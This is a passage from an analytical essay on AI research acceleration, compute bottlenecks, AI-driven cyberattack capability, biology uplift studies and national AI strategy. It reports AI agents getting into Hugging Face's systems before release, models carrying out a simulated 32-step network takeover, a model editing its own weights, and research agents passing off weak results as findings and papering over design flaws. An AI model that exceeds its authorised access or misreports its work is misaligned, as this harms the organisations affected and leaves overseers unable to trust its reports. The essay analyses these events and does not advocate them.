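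### Estimates and the dispute over computing power

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but when progress is steady, their ratio equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1, on the boundary. They also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise the ratio to 2.1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, concludes that the loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. If so, the first systems to fully automate AI research could produce far better ones within months, on the same chips.

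Most of the disagreement is about whether AI can speed up research without more chips. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and by one estimate OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the number of chips, the extra researchers may have to wait to run their experiments.

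Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give computing power two-thirds of the weight in research effort. An automatically generated summary of their article on the Effective Altruism Forum has annual growth rates, in logarithms, of 1.3 for computing power, 0.85 for research labour and 1.1 for software. The sums are:

growth of research effort = 2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

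λ/β = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

With a fixed stock of chips, research effort can grow only through labour, which makes up a third of it. The effective ratio therefore falls to about 0.32, far below 1.

This calculation still lets extra labour make up for missing chips to some extent. The research organisation Epoch AI worries that it might not do so for long. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes its argument that, if the two inputs complement each other, an acceleration "could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". Economists would write research effort as

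R = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where E is computing power for experiments, L is research labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution, here with equal weights. At σ = 0.7, a typical estimate for labour and machinery in American manufacturing, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would raise research effort only about fivefold. After that, rising difficulty would slow progress down again.

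AI laboratories differ from factories, and nobody has a good estimate of how easily labour can replace computing power in them (σ). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 2014–2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They found that labour could replace computing power quite easily in one version of their model, but not in the other, which allows for experiments that grow along with frontier models. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces much of AI Futures Project's disagreement with the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu to a quantity that nobody can measure yet.

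Eth and Davidson think that developers could find ways around the shortage. For example, better algorithms can reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and good researchers waste fewer experiments. This would help least with discoveries that are useful only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved the efficiency of training by about 2.5 times a year at the frontier but only 1.5 times at small scale. If so, a laboratory with clever AI researchers and no new chips might run out of improvements it could use. But developers may have found improvements that work best at large scale because they were buying more chips every year, and would otherwise have looked for other kinds.

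Training also takes time, often months for each generation, which limits how short the doubling times in the table can be unless developers can improve a model without retraining it. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports an early attempt, described in a November preprint. A model with 27 billion weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, edited some of them and raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. However, five of the eight reported sessions ended with the model withdrawing its edit. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains never built on one another and the experiment did not test recursive improvement.

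### What the companies measure

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models do. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). Claude "leads" at AL4, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL4 or at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was fully autonomous.

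Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the tasks, so outsiders cannot easily check its level or trend. The share of work that Claude leads also does not show how much faster the work gets done. By the bottleneck formula, if the 26 per cent that Claude leads took no time, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Human review of code had already become the constraint at Anthropic by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

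In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which works under human direction to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A more detailed report followed on 18 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. The results vary by task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

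OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily. In October, the average researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. That use would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. Because OpenAI is using its own product, this is weaker evidence of the agents' value than a customer's spending would be, but it is still some evidence, since OpenAI could have used the computing power for other things.

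### METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) combines benchmark scores into an index to compare the company's progress before and after October 2025. Progress since then has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain.

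Until then, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its own assessments. The technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a figure of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. In August 2025 experts had given a median chance of 20 per cent that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and software, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8 per cent. A twofold acceleration fourteen months later makes these low figures look doubtful, though it does not settle whether growth will triple by 2029.

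Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the result several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The comparison may understate the change, because the scenario's 50 per cent speed-up in early 2026 applied only to algorithms. If Anthropic's training compute kept growing four- or fivefold a year while the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, all of the acceleration had to come from software. If software had previously been improving threefold a year, its progress would have had to become about three times as fast. This rough calculation assumes that the index responds equally to better software and more computing power.

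The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Employees told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but the figure came from informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

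Readers also have to trust METR more than usual, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before a stock market listing at which it sought a $1.4 trillion valuation. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a sensible reason, but the public still can't check the report's conclusion.

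### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

Anthropic did not stop adding chips while METR was measuring, so the result says little about whether software progress could accelerate without them. Cunningham and colleagues had tried to answer that question in September. (Cunningham himself works at METR.) Their condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

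(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of software on capability) > 1

They take the return to research, the ratio λ/β from above, to be 1 and the effect of software on capability to be 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The remaining quantity must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

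To gauge AI's progress, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI tools was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. They think the staff exaggerated, so the true figure is probably lower. However, it is an average, and each new point seems to add more than the last.

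The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which the fourfold claim would already pass. Research effort may also have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is useful mainly because it identifies what AI companies would have to publish for anyone to tell which side of the threshold they are on.

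A self-sustaining acceleration might also stop after a while. If AI speeds up only some parts of the software, the other parts eventually limit the total gain. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run on chips. A kernel that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

### Research that no test can score

Most evidence of AI doing research comes from tasks with an automatic score, such as making a small model train faster. Kirgis and colleagues instead gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a supply of computing power. The original authors then graded the agent's papers.

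The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, then tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When automated reviewers objected to a flaw in the design, the agents mostly added a caveat to the text. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on one of the questions with different software, made nearly all the same mistakes.

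The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the study, had a position to defend, although they did not do the grading. Stronger models have come out since. Still, most of the failures were errors of judgement about which results were worth having and when to start again, and benchmarks with automatic scores hardly measure such judgement.

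There are some signs of change here too. In a test of research decisions that Anthropic reported, Claude Mythos Preview chose better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Colleagues who worked on later stages of training still credited people with all the ideas they named, and some complained of AI slop.

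### Limits outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong, but they expect most limits on AI's effects to remain. A better model cannot make patients respond faster in a drug trial, or authorize itself to sign a security assessment. They would add that a company that quickly develops successive generations of models in private learns little about these limits.

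People who see frontier capability as the main driver can accept these examples, because none of them involves AI systems doing AI research. Anthropic does not need a hospital's permission to use Claude to develop the next Claude. External limits would then delay the benefits without slowing the growth of capability, and society would face a much stronger system when the delay ended. Organizations also give up more by refusing a stronger system, which Amodei says led enterprises to shorten their procurement for Claude Code.

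But some external limits apply to the loop itself. Local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth in three years, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite from The Economist. A laboratory with no new data centres would have to rely on software alone, and its progress would then depend on the disputed values of λ, β and σ. Governments could also require a pause. Amodei called for slower development in September, while METR was still in Anthropic's offices measuring the pace of development there.

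### The predictions about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people have nearly reached the ceiling of some abilities. Elections are partly unpredictable, so no forecaster, however intelligent, would do much better than a trained team does now. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

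The prediction about persuasion now looks somewhat doubtful. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten champion debaters at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Donors give up money, but many are glad to have given, so the experiment does not quite test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. It does suggest that professional persuaders were well below the upper limit of persuasiveness, if there is one.

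The prediction about forecasting has held up better, though the margin was already narrow in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reported then that the best language model scored 0.101 on its test, ForecastBench, against 0.081 for superforecasters. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. From the trend, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Matching them would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who ruled out AI doing meaningfully better, and the test covers subjects such as prices as well as politics. If models passed superforecasters and kept improving, the idea of a ceiling close to human performance would be hard to defend.

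### Whether most of the value lies in ordinary work

Erdil, Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, who founded the company Mechanize to automate work with AI, expect AI to have enormous effects. Unlike the frontier side, they think most of the value will come from automating ordinary jobs throughout the economy. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American output, while research and development of every kind costs roughly 3.5 per cent. They also argue that research needs equipment, experiments and many supporting workers as well as clever reasoning. An AI that could do every part of it could probably do most other jobs too, so they expect firms to be automating widely before AI can do research on its own.

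The frontier reply distinguishes between the level of output and its growth rate. Saving all the wages of AI researchers would barely raise national output, but the aim of automating their work is to obtain, years earlier, the systems that could do the other 60 per cent. On this account, automated research comes first and leads to broad automation, and ranking the two by value does not establish which will happen first.

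If chips limit AI research, a company needs money to buy more of them, and wide use of its models is one way to earn it. Cunningham and colleagues include this in an extended version of their model, in which better AI raises revenue, revenue pays for chips and data, and these improve the AI. If this feedback loop is strong enough, AI progress could accelerate even if software improvements alone could not make it do so. Diffusion would then help drive frontier capability, much as Erdil and his colleagues would expect. At present, however, AI companies fund research mostly with investors' money, so they can spend much more than they earn from customers. It is unclear how long investors would keep funding this without seeing broad automation.

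### Whether general ability needs deployment

Those who think that general ability comes only from practice in the world, as Narayanan and Kapoor do with their example of the self-driving car, would expect an automated laboratory to become extremely good at AI research and not much else. Cunningham and colleagues model this idea mathematically by separating the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that produce economic output. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so software could improve faster and faster while broad capabilities improved at their old pace, because they need data that only clients, patients or courts can supply. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, with rapid progress in mathematics, software and games and slow progress in messier work.

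A supporter of the frontier view might answer that the laboratory is itself a workplace. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. They fixed bugs, argued over results and dealt with people's vague instructions, and the company could learn from all of it. But this experience covers only one industry, and a model could learn little from it about how a judge reacts to a weak brief.

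*AI 2027* gives the more important answer, that automated research might reduce how much practice a system needs. People learn a new job from far less data than current models do, so more efficient learning is clearly possible. If models could learn efficiently while in use, a system could enter a law firm as a beginner and improve within days. The narrow acceleration would then become broad. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as possible, but it would require automated researchers to produce a major new idea, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did worst at that kind of work.

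### From a lead in the laboratory to power outside it

When AI systems speed up AI research, a lead of a few months becomes a larger lead in capability. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If software doubles in quality every year, the leader's software is 1.4 times as good as the rival's. If AI systems have cut the doubling time to two months, it is eight times as good, and the rival cannot easily catch up by hiring. However, even a very large lead has no effect on the world until people outside the company use the software.

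The leader could then rent the system to others and buy most of the available chips with the proceeds. Or it could keep the system and start businesses that compete with its former customers, in which case established firms' slow procedures would no longer protect them. It could also offer better intelligence analysis or weapons design to a government, which might skip its usual procurement rules if it feared its rivals. Some uses, such as breaking into other people's computers, require no one's consent.

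Physical output would take longer, because a laboratory that could design a drug or a robot in a day would still need factories, materials and permission to test it. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops. The first improves only software, the second also improves chips, and the third also builds more chip factories. The software loop could run inside one company, on chips it already had, and would probably concentrate power the most. The other two would need suppliers and workers in many places, who could ask for a share of the gains or refuse to cooperate.

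The software loop is also the least visible to outsiders while it is happening. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration included three that METR could identify only by code. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, and none was available to customers when METR published its findings in November.

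## AI and computer security

A hospital or law firm that has not adopted an AI system usually gets little good from it and little harm. Computer security is an exception, because attackers can use AI against organisations that have not adopted it. Almost every large program contains vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that let an outsider do something the program's owner never intended. An AI model that finds one can help an attacker the same day. Defence takes longer, because the people who maintain the program have to confirm the mistake and write a patch, a small update that repairs it. Every organisation that runs the program then has to find its copies, check that the patch breaks nothing else, and install it.

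Narayanan and Kapoor accept this asymmetry, writing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about jobs depends on how slowly technology spreads, whereas their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability and on how well society prepares. Slow diffusion gives people time to adjust to changes in the labour market, but it makes a new capability more dangerous in computer security because old security flaws remain in place after attackers have become better at finding them.

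*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, argues that attackers lose less than defenders when an AI system fails. An attacker whose software succeeds three times out of ten can keep trying, although each failure may set off an alarm. A hospital could not use an automatic repair tool that crashed its systems even one time in a hundred. The gap between capability and reliability therefore slows attackers much less than it slows products for lawyers and doctors.

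Many defenders would also struggle to act quickly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. Large technology companies may be able to use AI to make their software much safer, but the paper argues that most companies are nothing like them.

### What the models can do

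The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts inside the network and must gain control of all of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

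A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 could be chance. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, involving industrial equipment, that the earlier version had failed to complete.

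No one defended the simulated networks, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, and that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against strong defences. The finding is still a concern because a school's network may well be small and weakly defended.

AISI also uses shorter tasks to track how fast the models are improving. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task the models could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 8 months. In February it revised this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The institute does not know whether these results reflect a faster trend or a single jump. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview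 solved all six every time, so the test can hardly measure that model's limits any more.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI assigned the rating itself, and a frightening rating can be good publicity. However, it also restricted what customers could do with the model, which presumably reduced its sales.

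In 2026, AI agents reached the computer systems of real organisations before public release, while their developers were still testing them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses one such case, in which OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper finds that even the European Union's duty to report such incidents has important limits.

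These incidents count against the diffusion framework's claim that risks arise at deployment rather than development. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a developer who connects an agent to a live network has already deployed it, even if nobody else can use it. That reply would preserve the claim, but it would also mean that safety rules that apply only from public release start too late.

### Project Glasswing and restricted access

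In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to twelve large technology partners instead of putting it on general sale. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them look for vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar model. About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra more widely, but the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and the company said only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

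Glasswing quickly found more vulnerabilities than maintainers could repair. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* that the model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic estimated that 6,202 of them were serious. According to the company's public dashboard, quoted on the Openwall security mailing list (Openwall, 2026), by 22 May it had told maintainers about 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of them, or about 6 per cent.

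In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) finds the small number of patches strange and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it but will not release the details. Disclosure timing is a fairly ordinary explanation for the small number. Anthropic notes that the software industry normally waits 90 days before making a new vulnerability public, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that is sooner. Glasswing had been running for about six weeks, so most maintainers were probably still within the 90 days. But Schneier's complaint about secrecy is fair, because outsiders cannot tell how many of the 23,019 possible vulnerabilities are real.

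Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching vulnerabilities have become the bottleneck. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes a backlog of reports so large that some bug-reporting programmes have closed, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. If AI companies keep finding vulnerabilities faster than maintainers can repair them, the companies will hold a growing list of unrepaired vulnerabilities that attackers would want to steal.

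### How much time the restriction buys

Restricting a model helps only until attackers can get an equally good one elsewhere. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor who uses the model or withdraw it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

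The gap with closed models depends on the kind of task. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one that was five months older. On the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not been the best of its time, so it seems to trail by more than seven months on long attacks. However, at list prices, one long attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about $1, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5.

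AISI warns that these results do not predict how soon an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so if the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model would match it between early August and early November 2026.

Defenders need some of that time to install patches. The 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly study of data breaches covers incidents up to October 2025, before these models existed. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations had fully patched only 26 per cent of the vulnerabilities that the American government lists as already exploited by attackers, so the 43-day median presumably covers only those they eventually patched.

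Suppose a defender finds a fault on the day a restricted model appears, and an open-weight model that could find the same fault follows 120 or 210 days later (about four or seven months). In the table, a minus sign means the open-weight model arrives before the repair is finished.

| Fault | Days to write a patch | Days to install or correct | Days to spare, four-month gap | Days to spare, seven-month gap |
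|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw, fast maintainer | 30 | 43 | 47 | 137 |
| Software flaw, maintainer takes the full 90 days | 90 | 43 | −13 | 77 |
| Weak password or wrong permission at an outside cloud supplier | 0 | 240 | −120 | −30 |

The 30 days are an assumption, and the 240 come from Help Net Security's report that half of such password and permission faults take nearly eight months to correct. For software flaws, the restriction gives a typical organisation enough time unless a slow patch coincides with a short gap. But the example assumes the defender finds the fault immediately. If finding it takes two months, every margin shrinks by 60 days, and with a four-month gap even the fast maintainer's users finish 13 days late.

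A median also doesn't show how long the slowest organisations take. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35 per cent of the vulnerabilities on the government's list were still open 28 days after their listing, counting each affected machine or program separately. About 9 per cent showed no sign of being repaired. Organisations repaired more than in any earlier year, but the number of cases had grown to 527 million, nearly eight times the number four years earlier. More discoveries by AI would probably lengthen these delays. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, supplied Verizon with over a billion repair records and sells software for managing vulnerabilities.

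The four to seven months also protect people less once a patch is public, because attackers can then learn that the old version has a flaw. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), AI is cutting the time attackers need to exploit a known vulnerability from months to hours. An organisation that takes 43 days to install a patch is exposed for nearly all of that time, whether or not an open-weight model has caught up. Restricted access mainly gives defenders time to find vulnerabilities and write patches.

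### Thompson's argument for extraordinary intervention

Some people conclude that governments should do more to keep dangerous models off the market. The journalist Derek Thompson admires the original essay by Narayanan and Kapoor and thinks it fits the economic evidence well, but in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) he asks what would follow if it were wrong. He points out that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets, whereas AI that improves itself might develop abilities that put great strain on economies, laws and governments.

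Thompson, as quoted in Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, thinks AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it develops capabilities that even its developers did not foresee, such as those for cyberattacks and biological weapons. If AI is abnormal in this way, he argues, governments have to create extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. The events of April 2026 fit his argument fairly well, since Mythos Preview far exceeded a trend that AISI had estimated two months earlier.

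Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens those who are not directly responsible, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. They object mainly that such measures would not work for long. Countries could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and the techniques for building it are well known. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, decide which other models companies could release, and tighten the rules as models became cheaper to train.

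Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how far such powers would extend. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the historical evidence is mixed, because Americans accepted more surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite. They do not oppose every restriction. They say tests before release could give defenders more time, and they consider voluntary tests a fairly mild intervention.

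Their optimism about defence comes from an earlier generation of tools. For years, free programs have searched software for vulnerabilities on a scale that no person could match. These programs helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have fuller access to the systems they test. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because the older programs only find vulnerabilities, whereas Mythos Preview also carried out a whole simulated attack, which would otherwise have needed a skilled person. Finding vulnerabilities is also no longer the main obstacle for most defenders.

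Both sides could accept a delay of a few months, but they disagree about what should happen when it ends. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) supports Narayanan and Kapoor on this point, since it predicts that controlled access and export controls will slow the spread of these capabilities only temporarily. It says that attackers have the advantage in the near term, but that defenders could gain it later if governments and companies invest enough.

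### Repairs for hospitals, schools and utilities

Project Glasswing started with large technology companies, which already have security teams. Repairs to their products help only those who install the updates, and some organisations install them late. Narayanan and Kapoor want schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government offices to have AI-assisted red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also want to extend rewards for reporting vulnerabilities beyond technology companies' products. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Essentials scheme helps organisations with basic protection against common online threats, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

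A list of software weaknesses is of limited use to a hospital that cannot install the patches it already has. Someone has to work out which old programs the hospital runs, test each patch on equipment that patients may depend on, and schedule time for that equipment to be out of use. A good repair programme would therefore have to pay for staff and for replacing unmaintained software, as well as for finding faults.

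AI could do some of this work. Abbasi wants systems that install repairs automatically, because he thinks more staff and better tools cannot close a gap of this size. One would also expect a company in his business to recommend this. Automatic repair would probably be suitable for office laptops long before it was suitable for hospital ventilators, where a bad patch could do more harm than the attack it was meant to prevent and someone would have to be accountable for the decision.

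Narayanan and Kapoor say that work on resilience is beginning in many industries but that governments' efforts have been underwhelming. One of the few American steps they mention is a letter in which members of Congress asked for better coordination. They think the federal government struggles to coordinate many agencies and local bodies, while the executive branch can restrict an AI company by itself. This explanation weakens their case. If restrictions last for months and repairs take years, neither will protect a badly run school network after the restrictions end and before the repairs are finished. They answer that governments should start now, because otherwise an emergency will push them into harsher and less effective measures.

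### Physical obstacles in biology

In computer security, a model that can explain how to carry out an attack can often carry it out too, whereas in biology a person still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. AISI reports that models far surpass experts with doctorates or similar experience on its biology questions, which the experts answered correctly 38 per cent of the time. But it warns that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the help a trained researcher could give in a laboratory.

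In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much models help beginners in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance, in 39 sessions of four hours.

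Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances of success by three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted much higher success rates, 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

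Other results suggest AI helped somewhat. The AI group succeeded more often in four of the five tasks and got further through almost all the intermediate steps. In an analysis the researchers added afterwards, which combined all the tasks, AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

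The trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, which are considerably stronger, or about people with more practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, they gave participants an equipped laboratory and materials, and kept the tasks separate. Someone acting alone would have to find the materials and combine all the steps, so the trial leaves out some of the obstacles that protect people in practice.

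These obstacles give governments places to intervene that computer security lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor propose better screening of orders for synthetic biological material and closer tracking of who has access to dangerous substances. Such checks can work through a fairly small number of suppliers, whereas a software patch has to reach every organisation that runs the program. The checks would matter even more if machines took over much of the laboratory work, because the difficulty of learning that work would then be less of a safeguard.

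## The Chinese and American AI strategies

Governments that worry about AI's dangers also worry about falling behind other countries. A country's position depends on its best laboratory if frontier capability drives AI's long-run impact, but on how well its ordinary firms, schools and offices use AI if diffusion does. In that case, a country could come second in building models and still gain the most from them.

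The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a detailed historical case for putting diffusion first in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

### How technology changes the balance of power

Many scholars of international relations attribute the rise of great powers to leading sectors, new and fast-growing industries such as cotton in the eighteenth century. In this view, the country that innovates first dominates the industry, takes most of the profits and grows faster than its rivals. Its advantage should appear early and mostly inside the new industry.

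Ding expects the advantage from AI to come late and to appear across the whole economy. No country can monopolise a technology as broad as electricity or AI, so the leading economies differ mainly in how many of their industries learn to use it, and that learning has often taken four or five decades. A country still needs to be fairly close to the frontier, but beyond that its advantage depends on how many of its people can adapt the technology to a particular trade.

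In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an interview on The New Bazaar podcast, Ding says he concentrates on engineers because an engineering discipline turns the best ways of using a technology into standard methods. Ties between universities and industry carry these methods to ordinary firms, which can then apply them without inventing their own. His book accordingly emphasizes "ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors".

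He tests the theory on three contests for economic leadership.

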